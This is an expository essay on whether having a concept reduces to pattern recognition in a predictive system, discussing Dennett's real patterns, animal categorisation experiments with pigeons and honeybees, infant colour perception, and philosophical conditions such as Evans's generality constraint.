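# Concepts and pattern recognition: whether concepts reduce to patterns in a predictive system

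## What concepts, patterns and predictive models are

Concepts are the parts of thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either one again in a different thought. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are, how people acquire them and which creatures have them. Pattern recognition is the simpler ability to respond alike to things that share some regularity and differently to things that lack it, and many machines have it. The question is whether having a concept is just a complicated form of pattern recognition or requires something more.

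For example, a packing house might use a camera to measure the colour of plums and a probe to measure how far their skin gives. A program trained on a few thousand plums that workers had labelled opens a gate when the readings fall on the ripe side of a line. A worker beside the belt picks up a plum and judges that it is ripe. The machine and the worker agree on most plums, and the machine may well be more accurate.

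But the worker can also think that the plums on her tree at home are not ripe yet, with none of them in front of her. She can infer that a ripe plum will be sweet and will not keep, or wonder whether cheese ripens in the same sense. If she learns that someone dyed a plum, she can change her mind about whether it is ripe, because she treats colour only as evidence. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, gives ripeness as an example of a concept that does not seem to be a mere cluster of perceptual features. Someone who thinks that a red fruit is probably ripe is already treating being ripe as something other than being red.

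Engineers could give the machine a sugar sensor, a memory of yesterday's plums and a forecast of how long each plum will keep. It is harder to say which addition, if any, would amount to a concept of ripeness, and whether all of them together would still be only more pattern recognition.

### Three views of what a concept is

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, items in the mind or brain that stand for things and combine into larger representations such as beliefs. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) give the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. These beliefs can cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben, which the view explains by the parts the beliefs share. Many of its defenders add that thought is compositional, meaning that the contents of a thought's parts and the way they combine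 determine the content of the whole. "The plum is riper than the pear" and "the pear is riper than the plum" differ in content because they arrange the same parts differently. Compositionality would explain how people with a limited stock of concepts can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Critics of the view object that people believe many things they have never represented. For example, most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though few have ever considered it.

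On a different view, a concept is an ability. The concept of a cat, for example, might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended this view with a regress argument. If understanding a word meant linking it to an item in the mind, we would still need to explain what that item means. His opponents answer that abilities need explaining too, and that mental representations may well be the best explanation of this one. They add that the view does little to explain how people can think so many new thoughts.

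A third group identifies concepts with abstract contents, the meanings that words and thoughts express. A person can learn something from hearing that George Orwell was Eric Blair, and these philosophers explain this by saying that there are two ways of thinking of the same man. Christopher Peacocke, who holds a view of this kind, argues that concepts are not mental representations, because some concepts may be beyond any human being and a representation has to be in someone's mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that a type of representation can exist without instances, much as a type of word can exist before anyone utters it. Defenders of the abstract view also need to explain what they mean by the metaphor of "grasping" contents that are outside space and causal relations.

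The choice affects what to look for in the plum sorter. If concepts are abilities, the machine has part of what it needs, because it tells ripe plums from unripe ones. If they are representations, the machine needs an internal item that stands for ripeness and can combine with other items. If they are abstract contents, nothing inside the machine or the worker is a concept, and the question is what it takes to grasp one. On all three views, one can ask what must be true of a thinker for her to have a given concept, and the claim that concepts reduce to patterns is a claim about what must be true of her.

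Having a concept is different from applying it. The worker has the concept of ripeness even while she is asleep, and she applies it when she judges that a plum is ripe. Khalidi separates the two because experiments on concepts mostly record what happens when people use them, by timing answers or scanning brains during a task, and the results may not show what having a concept consists in. Similarly, the plum sorter seems to apply the concept when its gate opens for plums that a person would call "ripe". But the tests philosophers propose for whether it has the concept require much more than correct sorting.

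### What people know about a category

Psychologists usually study concepts in a narrower sense, as the information people use to sort things and reason about them. For a long time the standard view was that people use definitions, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor". Few concepts turned out to have satisfactory definitions, and three other proposals replaced that view.

A prototype is a body of statistical knowledge about the features that members of a category tend to have. A thing belongs to the category if it has enough of these features. This fits the finding that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

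Exemplars are memories of particular members of a category, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon. A new object counts as a spoon if it is similar enough to one or more remembered spoons.

Psychologists use "theory" to mean knowledge of causes, functions and general laws, such as knowledge of what makes fruit soften. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. They seem to be reasoning about what makes an animal a skunk, since they would call it a cat if they went by appearance.

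Prototypes and exemplars both work through similarity, and so, roughly, does the plum sorter, but this doesn't show that concepts are similarity measures. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, reserves "concept" for the representation a person uses to think about something, and calls the information that goes with it a conception. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles has a concept of arthritis and a mistaken conception of it. Showing that prototypes are patterns would therefore account for conceptions but leave open what makes the person's thought a thought about arthritis. Similarly, Machery argues in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* that psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge that comes to mind by default when people categorise or reason, while philosophers use it for whatever allows people to have beliefs and desires about a thing. He thinks many of the disputes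 between them are empty for this reason.

### Patterns and compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the word "pattern" an exact sense. Dennett was asking whether beliefs are real, and began with a simpler case. He had a program print six frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, and the program added a different amount of random error to most of the frames. The crudest way to send someone a frame is dot by dot, at one bit per dot, which takes 900 bits. This "bit map" works for every frame, however disorderly. If a frame has few errors, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett's criterion is that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

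If nine dots are wrong, listing their positions takes 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to name any position in the frame. Even with a generous 100 bits for the rule, the message takes 190 bits instead of 900. If 225 dots are wrong, a plain list takes 2,250 bits and saves nothing. A code that exploits the fact that a quarter of the dots are errors reduces the exceptions to about 730 bits. With the rule, the total is about 830 bits, which is under 900, so the frame still contains the pattern. If half the dots are wrong, at random, no code helps on average.

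On this definition a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. Plums had regularities of colour and softness before anyone built a sorter. Dennett remarks that a human reader would see no order in a moderately noisy frame if its dots were rewritten as a string of hexadecimal digits, although the data would be the same. A pattern is therefore distinct from a pattern recogniser, which is the mechanism that responds to it.

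The definition is also very broad. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that any data set is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder, so it can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in one set of sea levels: a bulge at the equator from the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and local differences from tides and currents. McAllister also argues that compression does not single out the patterns that have a real cause, because a change in the surrounding noise can change which pattern compresses the data best. This is a serious objection to using compression as a test of what is real, but a weaker objection to the idea that concepts are patterns, since that idea does not require every pattern to be a concept. A reductionist still has to explain what selects the few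 patterns that matter to a thinker. Dennett appeals to how much harm errors do and how much calculation a creature can manage, so his explanation already depends on how a pattern is used as well as on the pattern itself.

### Predictive models

A brain cannot realistically aim to find the shortest possible description of some data, because no general procedure can compute that description's length. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) therefore turns to a related method that statisticians can use. They add the length of each candidate model to the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it, then choose the model with the lowest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he ignores the length of the instruction to repeat and counts each error as one bit.

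| Model | Length in bits | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Copy the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The first three rows are Gładziejewski's, and the second has the lowest total of the three. His list omits the model in the last row, although the string is exactly 01101110 written twice and this model has the lowest total of all. His point about balancing simplicity against fit still holds, but the omission shows a limit of the method, which ranks the models on the list and doesn't supply better ones.

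A predictive model applies the same kind of compression to inputs that arrive over time. It contains an estimate of the current state, uses it to predict the next input, and compares the prediction with the actual input. The difference is the prediction error. Suppose a model of one plum predicts a softness reading of 6 and the probe returns 8. The error is 2, and the model might move its estimate halfway, to 7, before it predicts again. If the errors are in the same direction for plum after plum, a slower process changes the model itself, for instance how fast it predicts plums will soften in warm weather. Engineers can compress a signal this way by storing only the prediction rule and the errors.

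Gładziejewski argues that brains learn about the world by building such models, and in doing so extract patterns, in Dennett's sense, from sensory input. He takes this as a literal description of what neurons compute, but acknowledges that other researchers treat the mathematics only as a useful tool. Either way, prediction alone does not distinguish the worker from the machine, because engineers could rebuild the plum sorter as a predictive model and it might still only sort plums.

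### Four answers

On the boldest view, concepts are patterns, or the mechanisms that recognise them. The plum sorter would then already have a crude concept of ripeness. Some research on animals uses the word in roughly this way. According to Shea, researchers there often test whether an animal's responses generalise across a category. This definition makes concepts easy to test for, but it is too broad. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different categories, and Shea observes that they can do so without any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thought.

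A more careful reductionist says that concepts are patterns organised and used in a special way. On this view, the worker's recogniser differs from the machine's in its connections: it contributes to her inferences, it can operate when no plum is present, and its results combine with those of other recognisers. The philosophers whom Khalidi calls minimalists hold a similar view. They require an ability to discriminate and certain abilities to combine, so they allow that infants and animals may have concepts. The careful reductionist's account is still a reduction because it appeals only to facts about patterns and their use.

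Others hold that concepts require representations or operations that pattern recognition does not provide. Khalidi makes an argument that could support this view, although he directs it at the theory that using a concept re-enacts perceptual states. He writes that joining perceptual features may yield "red and round", but thoughts also involve "or", "if", part and whole, and probability, and the theory has not explained where those come from. This is an objection to building concepts out of perceptions alone, but not yet to building them out of patterns, which need not be perceptual. Dennett, for example, describes a chess game encoded in a vast grid of flickering cells. Nobody could find this pattern by looking harder, but anyone who guessed the right interpretation could use it to predict what the cells would do.

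The dispute between these last two camps can depend on what counts as using a pattern. Suppose that thinking "the plum is riper than the pear" requires a mechanism that tracks which fruit is in which role. A reductionist will call the mechanism a way of using patterns, and an opponent will call it the separate repertoire. Unless they first settle what "using" means, they could agree about everything in the worker's head and still disagree.

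The remaining answer is that there is no single thing called a concept to reduce. Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories have too little in common to form one scientific kind, and that psychology would probably do better without the notion of a concept. He proposes eliminating the psychologists' notion rather than reducing it. He says philosophers mean something else by the word, so dropping it from psychology would not explain what allows the worker to think about ripeness at all.

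## Recognising a pattern without having the concept

Several creatures seem to recognise a regularity without having the matching concept. The best-known examples are an imaginary parrot from philosophy and the pigeons, honeybees and human infants that experimenters have tested. In each case the responses fit a category that people have a word for, but it is harder to find out whether the creature thinks of anything as belonging to that category.

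### The parrot that says "red"

The philosopher Robert Brandom, who develops ideas from Wilfrid Sellars, imagines a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. A human observer might make the same noise under exactly the same conditions. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom repeatedly introduces his view of mind and language by asking how the parrot and the human differ.

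Brandom thinks the observer differs from the parrot in grasping inferences, for instance that whatever is red is coloured. Reliability can't explain the difference, because the parrot may be as reliable as the observer. Iron also responds reliably, rusting in damp air and staying bright in dry air, and nobody thinks it has a concept of dampness. Brandom says that the parrot, like a thermostat that turns on the heating when it is cold, does not understand its responses, which mean something only to us. He calls what they both do "merely responsive classification" and contrasts it with classifying something under a concept. He also thinks it is uninformative to say that the observer is aware of red and the parrot is not, because "aware" here only means that the observer understands.

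If the observer learns that a red lamp is lighting the room, she will probably take back her report, or at least hesitate, while the parrot will go on squawking. If a real parrot did stop, or if it heard "the red one is under the cup" and then searched for a red toy, we would have some reason to think it had a concept of red.

The parrot in the example is given a single trained response and nothing else, so the example is not evidence about real parrots. It supports the claim that responding reliably should not be enough to count as having a concept. The boldest reductionists have to reject that claim, but more careful ones can accept it because they also require more than reliable responses.

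### Pigeons that sort photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five pigeons to peck a key when a photograph contained people. They used more than 1,200 colour slides, about half of which showed at least one person, and changed the slides from day to day. The birds learned quickly and also responded correctly to photographs they had never seen.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the experiment to other categories and reported it in more detail. Their eleven pigeons had to pick out photographs containing a target: trees for four birds, water for three, and for the other four a particular woman whom a photographer had followed on and off for about a year. The tree experiment used 1,840 photographs. Each session consisted of 80 slides in random order, about half of them with the target. Pecking at slides with the target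 earned food at irregular intervals, while pecking at the others earned nothing and could keep the slide on the screen longer. For slides with the target, the experimenters counted only the pecks before the first food arrived, because the food would have revealed that the target was present.

After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions in which every slide was new. The experimenters scored each bird by estimating how likely it was to peck faster at a slide with the target than at a slide without it. Suppose a bird pecks at two tree slides 50 and 30 times a minute, and at two other slides 40 and 10 times. Of the four possible pairs of a tree slide and another slide, the bird pecks faster at the tree slide in three, so the score is 0.75. A bird that pecked at random would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.853 for trees, 0.790 for water and 0.790 for the woman, and the birds scored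 clearly above chance in 103 of the 108 sessions with usable data.

The photographs that most of the birds got wrong were mostly ones that people also find difficult, such as a scene in which trees are barely visible. When the experimenters chose new slides that they considered hard, the accuracy of nine of the eleven birds fell close to chance. This makes it unlikely that the birds had been relying on a stray cue, such as a noise from the equipment.

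Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any feature that the tree photographs shared. The pigeons responded to trees whether or not they were green, leafy or upright, and most of the birds correctly rejected a stalk of celery, which is green and leafy. The researchers concluded that the birds respond to clusters of features, none of them necessary or sufficient, that roughly match the clusters people respond to. They also doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. Image classifiers now do this routinely, so success at a difficult sorting task is now only weak evidence that the sorter has a concept.

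Simpler explanations could also account for the birds' success. According to the lecture notes *Visual recognition by pigeons*, pigeons can remember a great many individual slides and can even learn "pseudoconcepts", which experimenters create by dividing slides arbitrarily into two groups. They might therefore sort a new photograph by its resemblance to ones they remember. Pigeons may also rely on small details. Some that had learned to pick out drawings of Charlie Brown from drawings of other characters responded in the same way when experimenters scrambled the parts of his body. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2012) think that pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features or dimensions.

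Pigeons can appear to recognise a person in photographs when they are responding to the background. Greene trained pigeons to respond to photographs of a particular person, then added that person to photographs that had never been paired with food. The birds still treated them as photographs without the person. In a later experiment, two birds that had earned food for responding to photographs of people responded correctly when unfamiliar people appeared against backgrounds that had never been paired with food. So at least some pigeons can learn to respond to the people in a picture.

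That falls far short of showing that they have a concept of a person. To show that, an experimenter would have to find the birds using the category for something other than sorting pictures. One of the experiments in *Visual recognition by pigeons* comes closer to this. Pigeons learned to tell pictures of corn from pictures of inedible objects. They then ate an odd red corn that tasted either good or bitter, and the taste affected how they later responded to pictures of it, a little as learning about dye changes what the packing-house worker thinks of a plum. However, the birds may only have associated the colour with the taste. It would be more convincing if they used the same information in a task where neither the corn nor a picture of it was present.

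### Honeybees and sameness

Trees tend to look like other trees, but examples of sameness need not share a colour or scent. Two blue cards are the same, and so are two whiffs of lemon. An animal that recognises sameness in new materials therefore can't be relying on their colour or scent, so many researchers regard the ability as a sign of abstract thought.

In 2001, Giurfa and colleagues tested whether honeybees could learn to choose by sameness or difference. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment. A bee met a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between an arm that displayed the same stimulus and an arm that displayed a different one. Some bees got a reward for choosing the match, and others for choosing the stimulus that differed. The sample changed from trial to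 trial, so a bee could not succeed by always flying to one of the two training stimuli.

The bees could still have memorised which combinations were rewarded, so the experimenters tested them with stimuli that had not appeared in training. They gave no reward in these tests, so the bees could not learn the answers during them. After 60 training trials, the bees chose correctly about 75% of the time with both old and new stimuli, compared with 50% for guessing. Bees that had learned to match smells could also match things they saw. Bees can learn a simple association in three trials, so this task is hard for them.

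According to the review *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, concept learning is now "well documented" in bees. But Cope and colleagues built a network that reproduces the results by very simple means. They modelled it on the mushroom bodies, insect brain structures that receive input from several senses and are important for learning.

The network relies on a known property of the Kenyon cells, which make up most of the mushroom bodies. When a bee meets the same stimulus again, these cells respond up to 50% less, and the reduction lasts several minutes. In the model, a stimulus produces an activity of 1 at the entrance and 0.7 if it appears again in one of the arms.

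The simpler of the two versions of the model then needs only one more cell to make use of this difference. The cell has a threshold, which the researchers set so that it fires for a new stimulus and stays silent for a repeated one. When it fires, it inhibits the output that sends the model bee into the arm. Learning changes the strength of this inhibition, *w*. Each time the bee enters an arm with a new stimulus, *w* changes by

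−0.03 × (*R* − 2/3)

where *R* is 1 if the bee finds a reward and 0 if it does not. If the bee is supposed to match, entering that arm is a mistake. *R* is 0, *w* rises by 0.02, and the bee becomes less likely to enter an arm with a new stimulus next time. If the bee is supposed to choose the different stimulus, entering that arm is correct. *R* is 1, *w* falls by 0.01, and the bee becomes more likely to do it again. If the bee enters the arm with the repeated stimulus, the cell is silent and *w* stays as it was.

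Whatever the model bee meets at the entrance will produce a weaker response the second time, so a value of *w* learned with one pair of stimuli works equally well with another. The fuller version of the model has 5,000 Kenyon cells and six inhibitory cells, and the researchers ran it about 360 times with different random wiring. Its results followed the same trends as those of the real bees. When the researchers prevented the inhibitory connections from learning, the model could no longer transfer the rule to new stimuli.

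The model could explain the bees' behaviour, but it may not be the right explanation. Experimenters have observed the Kenyon cells' responses weaken in real bees, but the role of the inhibitory cells is a proposal, and the researchers tuned the threshold to make the model work. According to *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, researchers still need to identify the circuits that real bees use. The model does show that an animal could pass the test by detecting that its response is weaker than usual, without comparing two things or having any internal item that stands for sameness.

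Cope and colleagues describe this as a limited form of concept learning, and conclude that learning abstract concepts may not be a higher cognitive process. One could equally conclude that the test does not require a concept of sameness. Which conclusion is right depends partly on whether the inhibitory cell's silence counts as representing that two things are the same. If it does, the representation is very restricted, because it only affects whether the bee enters an arm.

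Training animals on large sets of stimuli, as some researchers prefer, would not necessarily make the test more revealing, because Cope and colleagues say their model could in theory manage this too. A better test would separate matching the sample from having been seen recently. An experimenter could briefly show stimulus B to a bee, then present A as the sample, then offer a choice between A and B. Both would produce a weakened response, so the network would have no basis for choosing, but an animal that remembered which one was the sample could still match it. Longer delays would also help, because the weakening wears off. Honeybees can match only over short delays, as the model predicts. Capuchin monkeys can match over longer delays, so something else must explain their success.

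### Infants' colour categories

Infants are a different case, because nobody doubts that they will eventually have the concepts in question. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block uses infants' colour perception to argue that perception can categorise things without concepts.

Part of his evidence comes from how long infants look at colours. Infants gradually lose interest in a colour they have seen many times, and look longer at one that seems new. By about six months, infants who have repeatedly been shown the same green tend to look longer at a blue than at another green, even when both differ from the original by the same small amount. They seem to see colours in categories long before they learn any colour words.

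The rest of the evidence comes from tasks in which infants have to use an object's colour. For example, a green ball rolls behind a screen too narrow to hide two balls, and a red ball rolls out from the other side. An infant who concludes from the colours that there must be two balls should find this odd and look longer. Infants draw this kind of conclusion from differences in shape at only a few months old, but usually not from differences in colour until they are almost one.

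Block reasons that infants who had colour concepts would use them in tasks like this, so younger infants probably don't have them. But younger infants do perceive colours in categories, so their perceptual categories must be nonconceptual. The fact that an adult sees colours in categories therefore does not show that she is applying concepts to them.

One reply to Block is that infants may have a concept and not use it. An infant could have a concept of red and still ignore colour when working out how many balls there are, because colour is often a poor guide to whether something is the same object. A plum turns from green to purple, and a white ball looks yellow under a lamp. In 2004, Teresa Wilcox and Catherine Chapa got infants to use colour at an age when they usually ignore it, by first showing them that objects of different colours did different things. This suggests that infants usually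 fail at least partly because they don't apply what they already have. Block's defenders could answer that the demonstrations taught the infants something they had lacked, or just made the colours more noticeable.

Infants would give better evidence of a colour concept if they used the colour of a hidden toy to decide where to search for it, and did the same with unfamiliar kinds of toy. Block's inference relies on one kind of task, and would be much stronger if six-month-olds consistently failed at many different tasks like this, including some where colour was clearly relevant.

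Block also has a more general reason for separating perception from concepts. According to the survey *What Is a Concept?*, he thinks perception uses only iconic representations, which resemble pictures, while thought can also use representations made of separate parts, like sentences. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that perception has sentence-like representations as well. People can forget the colour of an object they have just seen and still remember its orientation, which would be surprising if they had stored a picture-like representation that fused the two. Block replies that the separate parts belong to a "cognitive envelope", a structure that thought puts around what we perceive. If Quilty-Dunn is right, seeing something as red could already be quite similar to applying a concept, and the infants' failure to use colour would show less about their perception.

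### The same sorting from different mechanisms

Two creatures can sort equally well for different reasons. Other experimenters repeated the pigeon experiment with four birds, giving two of them food for photographs with people and the other two food for photographs without people. All four sorted new colour photographs correctly, but only the pair fed for photographs with people could also sort new greyscale ones. Colour evidently mattered more to the other pair, which could not have been learned from the birds' performance on the colour photographs.

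A creature's success at sorting items doesn't by itself show how it sorts them, because several mechanisms can give the same answers on every item in a test. Testing more items of the same kind can show that the creature generalises, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that agree on all of them. To do that, an experimenter has to guess which shortcut the creature might be using and find items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a bird that relies on colour would sort grey photographs incorrectly.

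The bee model shows that bees could have passed the original tests without a concept of sameness, and the scrambled cartoons show that pigeons could have passed theirs without a concept of a person. Sceptics can't conclude from this that the animals lack those concepts.

If experimenters eliminated every shortcut they could think of, they would have good evidence that a pigeon responds to people and not to skin tones or backgrounds. But a reliable detector of people could do that without having the concept, just as a parrot could be right about red every time. To decide whether the pigeon has the concept, we would need to know what else it should be able to do with the category besides pick out its members.

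## What having a concept is said to require

Philosophers have proposed four main things that a creature must be able to do to have a concept, besides pick out the members of a category. Gareth Evans says a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts. The other three proposed conditions are that she can use those parts when nothing prompts her, draw inferences with them, and use them wrongly as well as rightly. A reductionist who accepts any of these conditions has to show that facts about patterns and their use are enough to meet it.

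### Recombining the parts of thoughts

Evans, a British philosopher, set out the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He requires that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* can also think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which he has a conception. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, point out that this wording covers only changes of predicate, although Evans clearly meant changes of subject as well. In a footnote he describes each thought as lying where two series of thoughts cross. One series keeps the predicate and changes the subject, and the other keeps the subject and changes the predicate. Two names and two predicates give a small table:

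| | is ripe | is bruised |
|---|---|---|
| **The plum** | The plum is ripe | The plum is bruised |
| **The pear** | The pear is ripe | The pear is bruised |

If the packing-house worker can think that the plum is ripe and that the pear is bruised, she must also be able to think that the plum is bruised and that the pear is ripe. She doesn't have to believe these other two thoughts.

Evans's argument depends on his view that having a thought means using several abilities at once. To think that the plum is ripe, the worker uses an ability to think of the plum and an ability to think of things as ripe. To think that the pear is bruised, she uses two more. She therefore has both abilities she needs to think that the pear is ripe. If she couldn't think it, we would have reason to doubt that she had been thinking of ripeness at all. She might only have had a single response to ripe plums, no part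 of which stood for ripeness.

The plum sorter has a response of that kind. Engineers could extend it to pears and bruises by giving each of the four cells of the table its own detector and lamp. The machine would light the right lamp in all four cases, but the lamps for ripe plums and ripe pears would have nothing in common. Ten fruits and ten conditions would require a hundred detectors. With one register for the kind of fruit and another for its condition, the machine would need only twenty, and any kind could go with any condition. This second machine meets the constraint within its small repertoire, but few people would say that it thinks about fruit, so recombination seems to be at most part of what having a concept requires.

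Some animal signals resemble the four lamps. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, such as leopards and eagles, and escape from each in a different way. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes a system in which each type of predator triggers its own type of representation, which triggers its own type of action. She calls its systematicity "quite thin" because each type of representation is an independent unit. A vervet could not use this system to represent an eagle as asleep.

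How demanding the constraint is depends on three questions that Clapp and Duhau identify: what counts as being able to think a thought, what thinking it involves, and how many recombinations the thinker must manage. If she must manage all of them and know what would make each one true, ordinary people probably fail. Evans conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that real thinkers only approximate. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) raises objections to two arguments for his strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. Peter Carruthers requires only some of the recombinations and concludes that invertebrates can meet the constraint. Clapp and Duhau observe that the most plausible readings have the fewest consequences. People who seem to disagree about whether honeybees meet the constraint may just be reading it differently.

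### Caesar and the prime numbers

Evans exempted category mistakes, combinations in which the predicate doesn't suit the category of its subject. Someone who can think that two is a prime number need not be able to think that Caesar is one. This exemption makes the constraint easier for people to meet, but it could also make it too easy for anything else to meet. If a creature can think of its nest as near and of its rival as angry but can't think of its rival as near, someone could always say that the missing combination is a category mistake for that creature.

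In 2004 Camp argued that Evans should have dropped the exception. "Caesar is a prime number" is absurd, but people can infer things from it, for instance that some prime number conquered Gaul. They rely on inferences like this to interpret metaphors such as Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". Camp thinks that a sentence with a role in inference can be true or false, and that a competent thinker ought to be able to grasp the thought it expresses.

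Her opponents reply that a sentence can be grammatical and still express no thought. A person who reasons from it may only be following the form of the words, as they could with a made-up predicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, theorists disagree about whether syntax, meaning or pragmatics (how people use sentences in context) explains what is wrong with these sentences. The thought may still be available if the only problem is that nobody would have a reason to say the sentence, but if the sentence has no content, there is no thought that anyone could fail to grasp.

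The example of the packing-house worker gives some support to Camp's view. When she wonders whether cheese ripens in the same sense as plums, she tries applying a predicate she learned from fruit to something of another kind. A strict rule about which subjects suit a predicate might have excluded the thought before she could find it useful.

### Numbers that animals can't recombine

A harder case for the constraint comes from animals' sense of number. In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck describe the view that humans and many other animals have a "number sense" that represents number as orthodox but contested. This sense is approximate, and whether an animal can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Ten seeds are easy to tell from twenty, but 100 are hard to tell from 110, although the difference is ten in both cases.

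Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that approximate representations of quantity violate the generality constraint and are therefore nonconceptual, although animals use them to make decisions. Suppose a bird can tell two piles of seeds apart only if one has at least a quarter more seeds than the other. It can represent both 20 and 22 seeds as fewer than 30. If its representations had recombinable parts, it could also represent 20 as fewer than 22, but it can't, because 22 is only a tenth more than 20.

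The bird can tell 20 from 25 but can't tell 22 from 25, so it treats 20 and 22 differently. This counts against the objection that it has a single representation meaning roughly "about 21", which would leave it with no parts to recombine and so no requirement to violate. A more serious objection is that the bird could have the thought in principle, but noise in its nervous system prevents it. People lose track of sentences with too many clauses, and nobody concludes that they lack the concepts in those sentences.

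A defender of Beck can answer that the two limits have different causes. A person with pencil and paper can work through the long sentence using the concepts she already has. The bird has difficulty because its representations of similar numbers overlap, and more time wouldn't change that. This seems right if the representations work as most researchers think, but philosophers can't settle how brains work by reflecting on concepts. If Beck is right, an animal can use a representation of a quantity to choose well without having a concept of that quantity.

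### Thinking without a prompt

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, adds a second requirement, stimulus independence. A conceptual thinker must be able to entertain many of the thoughts her abilities can form without directly confronting the situations they represent. The machine with two registers doesn't meet this requirement. It can make every combination in its table, but it represents a bruised pear only when one is on the belt.

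Planning shows why this matters. A worker who wants plum jam in the winter has to represent having jam before she has any, and think of the steps that would produce it, such as picking the plums in September, before she takes them. Representations that respond only to what is in front of her wouldn't help, however freely they combined. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as Plug-and-Play Devices*, makes the related complaint that most research on concepts concerns categorisation, because experimenters design their studies so that people can respond to a stimulus, although people also use concepts to work out what to do or what is true when no current stimulus prompts them.

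Every thought, however, has some cause, whether a smell, a word or the thought before. Engineers can also easily write a program that runs when no fruit is present, such as one that starts at midnight, reads the day's records and forecasts which plums will be soft by Friday. This program has stimulus independence if the term only means being able to operate without plums present, but nobody has it if it means freedom from every cause.

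Camp's requirement can survive this objection, because meeting it requires having many thoughts independently of the situation represented. The forecasting program produces one kind of thought on one kind of occasion. The worker might think about ripe plums because she has planned a cake, read a poem or argued about the price of sugar, and she might combine ripeness with something different each time. But this reply makes the condition a matter of degree, so the program would come closer to meeting it if it made more kinds of forecast on more occasions.

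Many cognitive scientists think that systematic recombination is enough for having concepts, while a long philosophical tradition requires language. Camp places her own condition between the two and accepts that conceptual ability comes in degrees. A creature can recombine more or fewer of its representations, and can do so in more or fewer situations that differ from the ones it represents. Language greatly extends both abilities, because speakers can combine almost any words into a sentence and use it almost anywhere. But a creature without language could have enough of both abilities to count as thinking with concepts.

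Scrub jays seem to meet the condition in part. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide worms, which the birds prefer, and peanuts, which keep better. When the jays returned after four hours, they searched mostly where they had hidden worms. After 124 hours, birds that had learned that worms decay searched mostly for peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food before the tests, so the birds couldn't have smelled which worms had gone bad. The jays evidently used information about absent food and how long ago they had hidden it. But they used it to decide where to dig in a familiar tray in front of them, and the experiment gives no evidence that they could use it for anything else.

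Even if the condition is a matter of degree, it doesn't follow that having a concept is just having more of what the plum sorter has, though that conclusion would suit the careful reductionist. Performance can improve gradually even when it depends on a mechanism that simpler machines lack altogether. Camp's account describes what the mechanism has to achieve, but leaves open whether a pattern recogniser could achieve it.

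### What follows from a judgement

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that judging a plum to be ripe means taking on a commitment. The worker has to know what else she is committed to, such as that the plum is sweet, and what her judgement rules out, such as that it is hard and green inside. She should also know what would count as a reason for her judgement. On this view, a concept's content is its role in inference, and having the concept requires some mastery of that role, which the parrot lacks.

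The plum sorter's response only opens a gate. Engineers could give the machine rules so that "ripe" produces "sell within three days" and cancels "store until October". Its "ripe" response would then have a small inferential role. Brandom would still object that the machine doesn't give or ask for reasons, which he takes to be something speakers do with one another. People who think inference can occur without conversation will find this too strict, and will ask instead how many inferences are enough.

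Experiments with animals have concentrated on simple cases of exclusion. An ape knows that one of two cups contains food, sees that one is empty, and chooses the other. It may have reasoned that the food must be in the second cup, but it could also just be avoiding the empty one. A better test uses four cups in two pairs. The experimenter hides one piece of food in each pair and shows that one cup on the left is empty. An animal that only avoids empty cups has no reason to prefer any of the remaining three, but one that reasons by exclusion should choose the other cup on the left, because it must contain food, while each cup on the right has only an even chance of containing it.

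Christopher Peacocke made the idea of inferential role more exact in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He tries to define each concept by the condition that a thinker must meet in order to have it. The simplest example is "and". Conjunction, the concept that "and" expresses, is the concept *C* such that a thinker who has it must find these transitions compelling:

- from *p* together with *q*, to *p C q*
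- from *p C q*, to *p*
- from *p C q*, to *q*

The thinker must find these inferences compelling because of their form, whatever *p* and *q* are. They must also be primitively compelling, meaning that her acceptance of them doesn't depend on having derived them from something else. Using the letter *C* keeps the definition from being circular, because the definition can then describe what the thinker does without assuming that she already has a concept of conjunction.

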